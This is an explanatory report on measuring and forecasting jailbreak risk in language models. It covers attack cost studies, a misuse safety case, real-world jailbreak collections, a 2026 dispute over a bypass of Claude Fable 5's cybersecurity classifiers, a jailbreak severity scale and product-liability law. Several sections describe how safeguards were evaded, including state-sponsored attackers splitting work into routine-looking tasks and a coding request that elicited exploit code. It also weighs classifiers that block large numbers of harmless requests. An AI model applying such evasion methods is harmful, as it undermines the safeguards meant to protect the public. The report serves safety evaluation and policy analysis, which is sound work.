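The evidence comes from open models with three to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and from at most 400 English prompts in one dataset. Most of the experiments added noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, which a customer of a hosted service can't do. The theory doesn't cover attackers who learn from the model's responses. The automated judge that flagged harmful responses is another weakness. When people audited one model's responses, they agreed with only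 14% of the main judge's flags. The growth in ν also appeared with a stricter judge, and people agreed with 79% of that judge's flags, so the finding about the curve is better supported than the success rates.

A judge's errors matter more as the number of attempts increases. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests within 1,000 attempts.

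### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A developer who wants to know about one-in-a-million failures before release can't usually run millions of tests. Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that produced a safe answer in testing still has some probability of producing a harmful one, and they measure or calculate this probability for each test prompt. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities for n prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

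1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the forecast focuses on those. It assumes that −log₁₀ p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has p = 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 10⁻³, then −log₁₀ p has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is then 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, for 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1.69), or 2%, for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

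In tests with requests for dangerous information, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The paper's largest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude, far less than going from 1,000 prompts to a day's traffic would require. The test prompts came from the same distribution as the later ones, and the simulated attackers did not adapt.

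Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. Part of the reason may be that the highest scores do not lie on a straight line, so extending the line gives the wrong answer.

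A small test set may also lack a rare kind of prompt. In an artificial game where users tried to extract a password, Schwarzer and Niekum made 0.32% of the prompts much more dangerous than the rest. A test set of 44 prompts contained none of these about 87% of the time, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. For a developer, a new jailbreak is this kind of rare prompt, and they can't calculate how the model will respond to it from the older prompts alone.

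Other methods measure small probabilities directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses an unsafe version of a model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. For example, if the unsafe version answers a prompt harmfully one time in ten, and each harmful answer is 100,000 times less likely from the real model, the real model's rate is 0.1 / 100,000, or one in a million. A few hundred samples could be enough to estimate this. But each estimate covers only one prompt, so someone still has to choose which prompts to test.

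### Hours, computing and money

Attempts can differ greatly in how much computation they take. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow a measure from computer security called the *work factor*, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system. They ran three kinds of attack on one open model with seven billion parameters, allowing ten steps each. To succeed on half the requests, the most demanding kind needed about 400 trillion operations per request, and the least demanding needed 23 trillion. Within a single model, the computation needed varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm, so a single figure for the whole model can obscure a category that takes less computation to attack.

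The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort in expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours. AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A worst-case claim that no jailbreak exists would have been false for both models, but the difference between ten minutes and seven hours may matter in practice.

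Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal attack, which they defined as one that succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques. The average cost of finding a universal attack was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound for those models.

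That bound applies to someone who searches in the same way. When experts chose the combinations, the share of attacks that were universal rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The study also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses. An effort figure therefore also needs a threat model that specifies who is searching, with what methods, and what counts as success.

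### From effort to an estimate of risk

Knowing that an attack takes seven hours of expert work doesn't tell us how many people that would deter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use such measurements to estimate harm. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who use an AI assistant to attempt something that could cause large-scale harm.

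The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A *red team*, a group paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers to them. For each member, the developer plots the number of answers obtained against the time spent, and grades each answer from useless to as helpful as the unprotected model's. A separate test estimates how much time attackers would lose to account bans. The combined results give E(r), the time that safeguards add to r requests.

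The next step is to estimate the chance p(t) that someone who spends time t on the whole project will succeed. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards. Then r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected assistant and r/Q + E(r) days with a protected one. The model assumes that the person makes the same progress in either case:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

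Finally, the developer estimates how many people try each year (a), the damage from one success (D), and the distribution f(t) of how long people are willing to spend. The expected damage per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates the risk in a world with the protected assistant and in one with no assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds, which the developer compares with a limit set in advance.

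As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 people try each year, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, the work takes 100 days and 200 requests, and 20% of people would spend that long. That gives 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 success a year. If safeguards add half a day per request, the work takes 200 days. If only 2% of people would spend that long, the expected number of successes falls to 0.1 a year. Without an assistant, the work might take 300 days and 0.5% of people would persist, giving 0.025 successes a year. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.075 successes a year compared with having no assistant.

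The result depends heavily on how much time people would spend on an attack, which nobody can measure well. If 4% of people rather than 2% would spend 200 days, the added risk more than doubles, to 0.175. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for this distribution and call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

The result also depends heavily on several other assumptions. The test requests have to represent what real attackers would ask, and the red team has to be more competent than the average novice and have good reason to try hard. The model treats people's attempts as independent and their number as fixed. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that users would ask a protected assistant the same questions in the same order. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but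 argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. That is easier for some assumptions than for others, since a developer can hire a better red team but has no obvious way to put an upper limit on the number of people who will try.

### When one person's effort serves everyone

The time it takes to find a jailbreak is a poor measure of the effort needed to use it. If one expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, that works out to about 25 seconds of searching per user. In the invented example, a jailbreak that removed the half-day delay per request would raise the added risk from 0.075 to 0.975 successes a year, a 13-fold increase. Automation has a similar effect, since a search that once took an expert an afternoon may come to require only a small amount of money for computing.

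How much sharing helps depends on what people share and where they use it. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, the prompts worked 20% of the time, which means five attempts on average for one success. Attacks tend to work less well when copied to a different model. In one test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, attacks prepared on one open model succeeded on only 15% of requests to another. Developers also block prompts that circulate widely. The effort an attack takes may therefore rise after a repair or fall after a leak.

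Clymer and colleagues respond to this problem by continuing to measure effort after release. Their red team may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as an attacker could, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. When they simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing, the risk took three months to reach the limit under their example settings, because novices still needed time to carry out their projects.

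That simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not attract more people, which seems optimistic. It also gives little reassurance about harms that take a few days or a handful of requests, which Clymer and colleagues say their approach has difficulty with. For slower harms, the claim could at least be refuted. If a red team member found a quicker way past the safeguards, or a repair took longer than a month, that would be evidence against it.

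### Failures of unequal severity

A count of attempts also doesn't measure how bad the failure is. Suppose one service gives 1,000 mildly offensive answers a day, and another gives one answer in 1,000 days that does a million times as much damage as one of those. Their average damage per day is the same, but a count of failures makes the second service look a million times safer. The success rates in these experiments have the same limitation. Hughes and colleagues counted a fragment of useful information and a full set of instructions as one success each, and the forecasts that Schwarzer and Niekum tested on users' prompts were about the first word of a reply.

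The safety case accounts for severity by grading each answer and multiplying the chance of success by the damage D. A severity scale for jailbreaks could record some of the same information without a full estimate of risk. But D is another expert estimate, and there is little evidence to check it against for a disaster that has never happened. More red-team testing can improve the estimate of effort without making D any more certain.

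## Evidence from deployed systems and the Claude Fable 5 dispute

Most of the attacks described so far came from researchers, hired testers or simulated attackers. Evidence about real attackers is scarcer, and it suggests that they seldom use the methods in the research literature. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued this in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), using cases from industry. One case involved a commercial system that detects phishing pages (fake login pages used to steal passwords) partly by how they look. The phishers who gave it trouble used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. An attacker who can succeed that way has little reason to calculate tiny changes to pixels.

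People who jailbreak chatbots also tend to use simple methods. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2023), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other public sites over about a year. Five of the prompts had a 95% success rate against two OpenAI models, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. An attacker could have copied them without any skill. But the collection doesn't show how many people used the prompts to do harm, since people also share jailbreaks for fun.

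Logs of ordinary chats are better evidence of how people use these systems. Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who let them record the conversations, and published a million of them as *WildChat* (2024). At least one of two automatic filters flagged about 10% of users' messages as toxic, but both agreed on less than 4%, so the estimate more than doubles if one filter's flag is enough. *WildTeaming* (2024) searched this log and a similar one for jailbreaks, which users had tried without being asked to attack anything, and sorted the results into about 5,700 groups of tactics.

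More recent evidence comes mostly from AI companies' own investigations. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The attackers claimed to work for a security firm and divided the operation into small tasks that looked routine.

A log of those tasks would have looked much like the log of a real security test. Logs record what somebody typed, when, and from which account, but not whether they had permission to test the system or what they did with the answer. Investigators can sometimes infer intent from a long series of requests, which is one reason Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days. They still can't see the work of someone who spreads requests across several companies or runs a model on their own computer. Investigators can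 therefore use a log to count how often a kind of request occurs, but they often can't tell from it whether a particular request is natural or adversarial by origin.

In June 2026, this problem led to a public dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, after researchers got past its safeguards with a request that many honest programmers might make.

### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for risky requests and responses. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry,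 or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In its launch post, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests.

The post called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" but said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It described the aim as making jailbreaks slow and costly enough for Anthropic to detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gave a more specific expectation, that the cybersecurity classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

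The launch post also said that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. A note under the chart said that no one tried to evade the safeguards in these tests. In one such test, described in the system card, a model is told to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. This is good evidence about how the safeguards handle open requests for help with an attack, but it is little evidence about disguised ones.

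For that, Anthropic relied on tests in which people or programs tried to get past the safeguards:

| Test | System under attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 | No harmful answers |
| Automated attacker with up to 400 turns, able to go back or start again | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Public competition, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, none universal |
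| Private competition, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak |
| Experts at AISI | Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single requests within a few hours, and partial success on longer tasks after about two more days |

The results for single requests show the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. An outside partner tried 30 public techniques and got no harmful answers. AISI's experts, who could develop a new attack against these safeguards, got answers to offensive cybersecurity questions within hours. Both teams tested the launch version.

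Anthropic's launch post also said that an outside competition had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The system card explains that those hours are an estimate based on the public competition's roughly 100,000 attempts, or about 36 seconds each. Most of that testing was on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not on Fable 5 itself. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the system blocked them. Real attackers might be able to do both. The system card states these limits, but the launch post doesn't mention them.

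Other testers had mixed results against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, one of the harder tasks, using a method that had worked on an earlier version of the safeguards. Adapting it to the launch version took five days. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to make the model write ransomware and failed.

Whether the safeguards met the "several days" standard depends on what counts as a failure. If one harmful answer is enough, they failed within hours. If the attacker has to complete a long attack reliably, they had not failed when AISI reported its interim findings, though AISI was working on changes that might have succeeded. AISI also warned that its testing time did not measure how robust the safeguards were, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task during a short test.

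### The order of June 12 and the new classifier

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found that an ordinary-looking coding request got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards were meant to block. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers described this as a jailbreak and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. It also reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on June 11, during a call arranged for another purpose. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called administration officials that evening or the next morning.

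On June 12 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. The department approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

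Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The announcement doesn't say how many cases Anthropic tested or how well the classifier works against versions of the technique changed to evade it, so the 99% figure is an average-case claim about one known attack.

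The repair also made the classifier flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but some increase was likely, because a classifier that blocks an ordinary-looking request will tend to block similar requests made for ordinary reasons. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, had predicted this kind of harm before the repair. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behaviour couldn't be meaningfully fixed and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, Anthropic could block the technique in its original form, but Moussouris was right that harmless work would suffer.

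### Was it a jailbreak?

Anthropic's account of the finding changed somewhat over the month. Its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company argued that withdrawing models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to everyone. Axios reported that Anthropic officials also told the administration that the finding did not show a flaw in the safety systems.

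By June 30 Anthropic was using "bypass" and "jailbreak" as synonyms and classing the finding as a minor jailbreak. It also disclosed that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but maintained that the technique gave access to no ability unique to Mythos 5. Three less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

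Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic had asked her for an opinion on Amazon's report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In her view, the requests worked because they were defensive. Software maintainers need a model to repair flaws, explain the repairs and write tests for them, so a model that refused would be less useful for security. This is a strong argument for allowing the work, but a weaker one for concluding that no jailbreak took place, because Anthropic had set the safeguards to block some of this work and the researchers obtained it anyway.

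Other security researchers accepted that jailbreaks exist but objected to the government's response. AI Village has run several public events for attacking AI models. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* agreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that determined attackers can get past guardrails, but argued that this is true of all language models. A policy demanding perfect resistance would therefore be impossible to apply consistently. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

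The administration saw the finding as a failure of the barrier between a public product and a dangerous one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down without providing details of the threat.

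The administration had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic itself had said that the underlying model could make cyberattacks much easier, and the safeguards were the main thing keeping those abilities from the public. If an ordinary-looking request could get past them, officials could reasonably wonder which other abilities were accessible. Amazon's examples were mild, but the researchers may not have tried anything harder. An administration official also told Axios that the government had not restricted other models because they didn't reach Mythos's level of ability.

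But that reply works only if the technique unlocked abilities that other models lacked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's reading of the report both suggest otherwise. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The public evidence therefore favours the view that the finding was minor, though most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert the company chose. A stronger test would check whether the technique also produced results that only Mythos 5 could achieve.

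The administration did not publish its full reasons and may have had others. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had used, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed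 the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Another developer could not learn from any of this how much resistance to jailbreaks would have been enough.

The disagreement is partly about what "jailbreak" means. If it means any prompt that gets something the safeguards were set to block, Amazon found one. In a later post, Anthropic defined jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting", which would seem to exclude a request that programmers make every day. The input was adversarial in origin, because the researchers were testing the safeguards, but its form was natural and probably common. The failure matters under either label, because the safeguards are meant to resist deliberate misuse and an attacker could send the same words.

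### The safety margin

Anthropic called the finding minor mainly because its classifiers block more than the company considers dangerous. The classifiers can't reliably distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless one that resembles it, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a *safety margin*, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

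An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a small margin, its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. With a large margin, it catches 99% and wrongly blocks 4%.

| | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get through | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 40,000 |

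The larger margin stops 90 more harmful requests a day, but blocks about 390 harmless requests for each harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful request could do and how many harmful requests there are. The logs are not a reliable measure of that number.

The margin creates two boundaries, one around everything the classifiers are set to block and a smaller one around what Anthropic considers harmful. In a *minor jailbreak*, a request gets past the classifiers but the response falls between the two boundaries. A *narrow harmful jailbreak* produces one kind of seriously harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious category. Anthropic says all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 were minor.

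Amazon's finding refutes the claim that nobody can obtain what the classifiers are set to block, but a response inside the margin doesn't refute the claim that nobody can obtain seriously harmful help. Similarly, if a bridge has a weight limit of 20 tonnes but can carry 40, a 25-tonne lorry that crosses it safely shows that the limit isn't enforced, but not that the bridge is weak.

The comparison works only if somebody has fixed the inner boundary in advance. An engineer can calculate a bridge's strength before any lorry crosses it. Anthropic's launch post had said that the classifiers were deliberately cautious, but the company published its detailed list of what they should and should not block only after Fable 5 returned in July. Until then, outsiders could not check precisely whether a response lay inside the margin. The exact limit was specified only after the failure, as it was with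 the tape on road signs.

The July list has four categories. *Prohibited* work, such as writing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. *High-risk dual use* includes breaking into systems and developing exploits, which professionals do in authorised tests. *Low-risk dual use* includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. *Benign* work includes debugging, managing updates and fixing simple or already known flaws.

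Most of what Amazon reported fits the low-risk or benign categories, if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same. The single exploit demonstration fits less well, because exploit development is in the list's high-risk category and, according to the list, Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic can reply that even its small models could write this exploit, but then the category depends on how difficult the task is for other models as well as on the kind of task.

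Two of the distinctions in the list also depend on facts outside the request. Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation, so it planned to block such work in Fable 5 until it had better ways to identify trustworthy users. Whether a search for flaws counts as high-risk or low-risk depends on what other models can find. A classifier can't determine either fact from the text alone. Identity checks could help with the first, and the second changes whenever another company releases a better model.

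### Scoring jailbreaks by severity

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun to draft a common way to rate jailbreaks. The early version, the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores, which the draft calls axes:

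- **Capability gain (g)** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth (b)** is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation (w)** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
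- **Discoverability (d)** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person has kept confidential, scores 0.

The calculation starts with capability gain. If g = 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the sum

g + b + w + d

determines the initial level. Reviewers can raise this level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, for example, or if a repair will take a long time.

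Because the scores are added, a small gain that anyone can easily obtain may rate as high as a larger gain that few people can obtain. Publicity can also change the rating. If a confidential technique appears in the news, d rises even though the model and the technique haven't changed.

Anthropic illustrates the effect of time with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw at that time would have given an attacker something new and dangerous, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could find it. So g would have been above zero, and the other three scores would have counted. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak has g = 0 and is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

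In both cases, the same request gets past the same safeguard and the model finds the same flaw. Only the attacker's alternatives have changed. The score is a reasonable measure of the added danger, because blocking the answer today would protect almost nobody. It also doesn't require deciding whether the sender was an attacker, a researcher or a programmer, since it depends on what the technique would give to an attacker who had it.

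But the scale would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, g was probably 0 and the finding was informational. If the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, g would have been high. The two sides would have had to argue about the value of g instead of the meaning of "jailbreak". That is an improvement, because people can test other models on the same task and compare the results.

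But a severity score doesn't capture everything a failure shows about the safeguards. A technique that finds only Log4Shell today may work because the classifier misclassifies a whole category of requests. If the developer uses the same classifier on a more capable model next year, the same weakness could let through something new. The draft partly addresses this by letting reviewers raise a score when the rubric's score is too low for the real risk. But a finding scored as CJS-0 could easily get little attention, even though it is early evidence of a weakness. A developer would need to record separately whether the safeguard did what it was set to do.

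Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools also makes one company's score depend on other companies' decisions. If a rival releases a model that will find a certain kind of flaw for anyone, a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 find such flaws may fall to CJS-0, and Anthropic would get a better score without having improved anything. If several companies each justify a weak safeguard by pointing to the others, all of their jailbreaks could score zero while attackers have plenty of help, because the scale measures the danger that one more source adds, not the total danger.

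The score also doesn't account for the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A developer could reduce the number of severe jailbreaks by making its system refuse nearly all work on software, and the scale wouldn't show how much less useful the system had become to programmers. Rating jailbreaks by severity therefore doesn't settle which inputs from programmers a system should handle.

Anthropic has since changed its answer to that question. Its later model Fable 5.1 has greater cybersecurity abilities and a wider safety margin, but Anthropic allows all of the model's users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The newer model is therefore supposed to do on request some of the work that Amazon's researchers had to bypass the safeguards to get in June.

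## How courts define ordinary use and foreseeable misuse

Anthropic changed its own rules when it wanted a later model to do work that Fable 5 had refused. A maker has less freedom once its product has injured someone, because a court can decide that the design should have accounted for a use the maker never intended. American judges have long disagreed about how far makers must anticipate such uses. Most of the law on this is state law, so it varies by state, and federal courts often have to apply it.

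A person injured by a product can usually sue its maker for *negligence*, claiming that the maker failed to take reasonable care, or under *strict liability*, claiming that the product was defective, however careful the maker was. Under both, the result can depend on which uses of the product the court takes into account.

### From intended use to foreseeable use

In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by two votes to one that the "intended purpose of an automobile does not include its participation in collisions", even though the maker can foresee them. Roy Evans was killed when another car hit his Chevrolet station wagon at an intersection and its side collapsed. His family's lawsuit argued that General Motors should have built the frame with steel side rails, as a competitor did. The majority rejected the claim, reasoning that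 General Motors also knows people sometimes drive into water, but nobody suggests that it must fit cars with pontoons.

The third judge, Roger Kiley, thought a carmaker should give reasonable protection in accidents that it can expect and a careful driver can't avoid. He pointed out that more than 45,000 Americans a year were dying in traffic. He also quoted a General Motors advertisement that praised the steel side rails on its 1959 Oldsmobile as added protection against side impacts.

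Two years later, another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, took Kiley's side in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft back into his head. The solid shaft ran from just in front of the front tyres to directly in front of the driver. General Motors again argued that collisions were not part of a car's intended use. The judges called this view "much too narrow and unrealistic", citing an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. Although nobody buys a car in order to crash it, the judges considered collisions "statistically inevitable" when people drive.

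The Eighth Circuit limited this duty in two ways. A maker doesn't have to build a car that is accident-proof, or one that floats. And if the design did not cause the crash, the maker pays only for injury beyond what the driver would probably have suffered in a reasonably designed car. The ruling allowed Larsen to try to prove that the Corvair was defective, which the court did not decide.

Neither court doubted that General Motors could foresee collisions, but they disagreed about whether that mattered. *Evans* held makers responsible only for the conditions a product is meant for, while *Larsen* also held them responsible for conditions that predictably arise from its use. Other courts increasingly followed *Larsen*. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court of California repeated its earlier view that vehicle makers must take accidents into account even if a collision is not a "normal" use.

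### Two tests of a design defect

Courts often draw on the *Restatements*, which are summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement binds a court only if the state adopts it. Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965) makes a seller strictly liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". Under an official comment, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect.

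In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of California rejected that as the only standard. Ray Barker, a beginner, had been operating a loader that could lift 5,000 pounds to 32 feet. The regular operator had called in sick because he was afraid to make that day's lifts on such steep ground. When the load seemed to tip, Barker's co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away.

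Barker's experts said the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The maker's experts replied that he had misused it on ground it wasn't suited to, and that seat belts would have made it harder to escape in an emergency. The trial judge told the jury that a design is defective if it makes the product unreasonably dangerous for its "intended use", and the jury found for the maker by ten to two. The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment, partly because the jurors might have thought that a beginner's use was foreseeable but not intended.

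It held that an injured person can establish a design defect in either of two ways:

- **Consumer expectations.** The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- **Risk against utility.** The design caused the injury, and the maker can't show that its benefits outweigh its dangers. The jury can consider how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what new problems it would have created.

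The court wanted both tests because consumers can expect too little. They may know that a lawn mower has an unguarded hole, but that doesn't make the hole a good design. Often they don't know how safe a product could be. Consumer expectations therefore set a minimum standard, and a product that meets it can still fail the other test.

The jury may use hindsight when it weighs risk against utility. A maker can still lose if the design turns out to be too dangerous, even if it took every precaution that seemed sensible at the time. The court also put the burden of proof on the maker because the maker knows most about the alternatives.

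The Third Restatement (1998) is more favourable to makers. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and not using it made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person generally has to prove that such an alternative existed. Failing to meet consumers' expectations does not by itself make a design defective.

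The choice of test could matter for a camera that misreads a sign with a small sticker on it. A driver who can read the sign easily may expect the camera to read it too, even if no camera on the market could. That expectation would help the driver under the consumer-expectations test but not under section 2(b).

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

In a footnote, the Eighth Circuit quoted a standard way to decide whether a danger is unreasonable, which is to compare the likelihood and gravity of the harm with the burden of preventing it. As a formula, a maker should take a precaution if

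B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm.

In *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.* (1970), the driver of an earth-moving machine could not see a person standing anywhere from 1 to 48 feet behind it. The Supreme Court of California held that a jury could find the maker at fault for not fitting two rear-view mirrors or something comparable.

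The following figures are invented. Suppose the mirrors cost $100 per machine, one machine in 1,000 backs into somebody during its working life, and the average harm is $1 million. If mirrors would prevent half of these accidents, their expected benefit per machine is

0.5 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $500.

The mirrors are worth five times what they cost. They would be worth fitting as long as they lowered the probability of an accident by more than 1 in 10,000.

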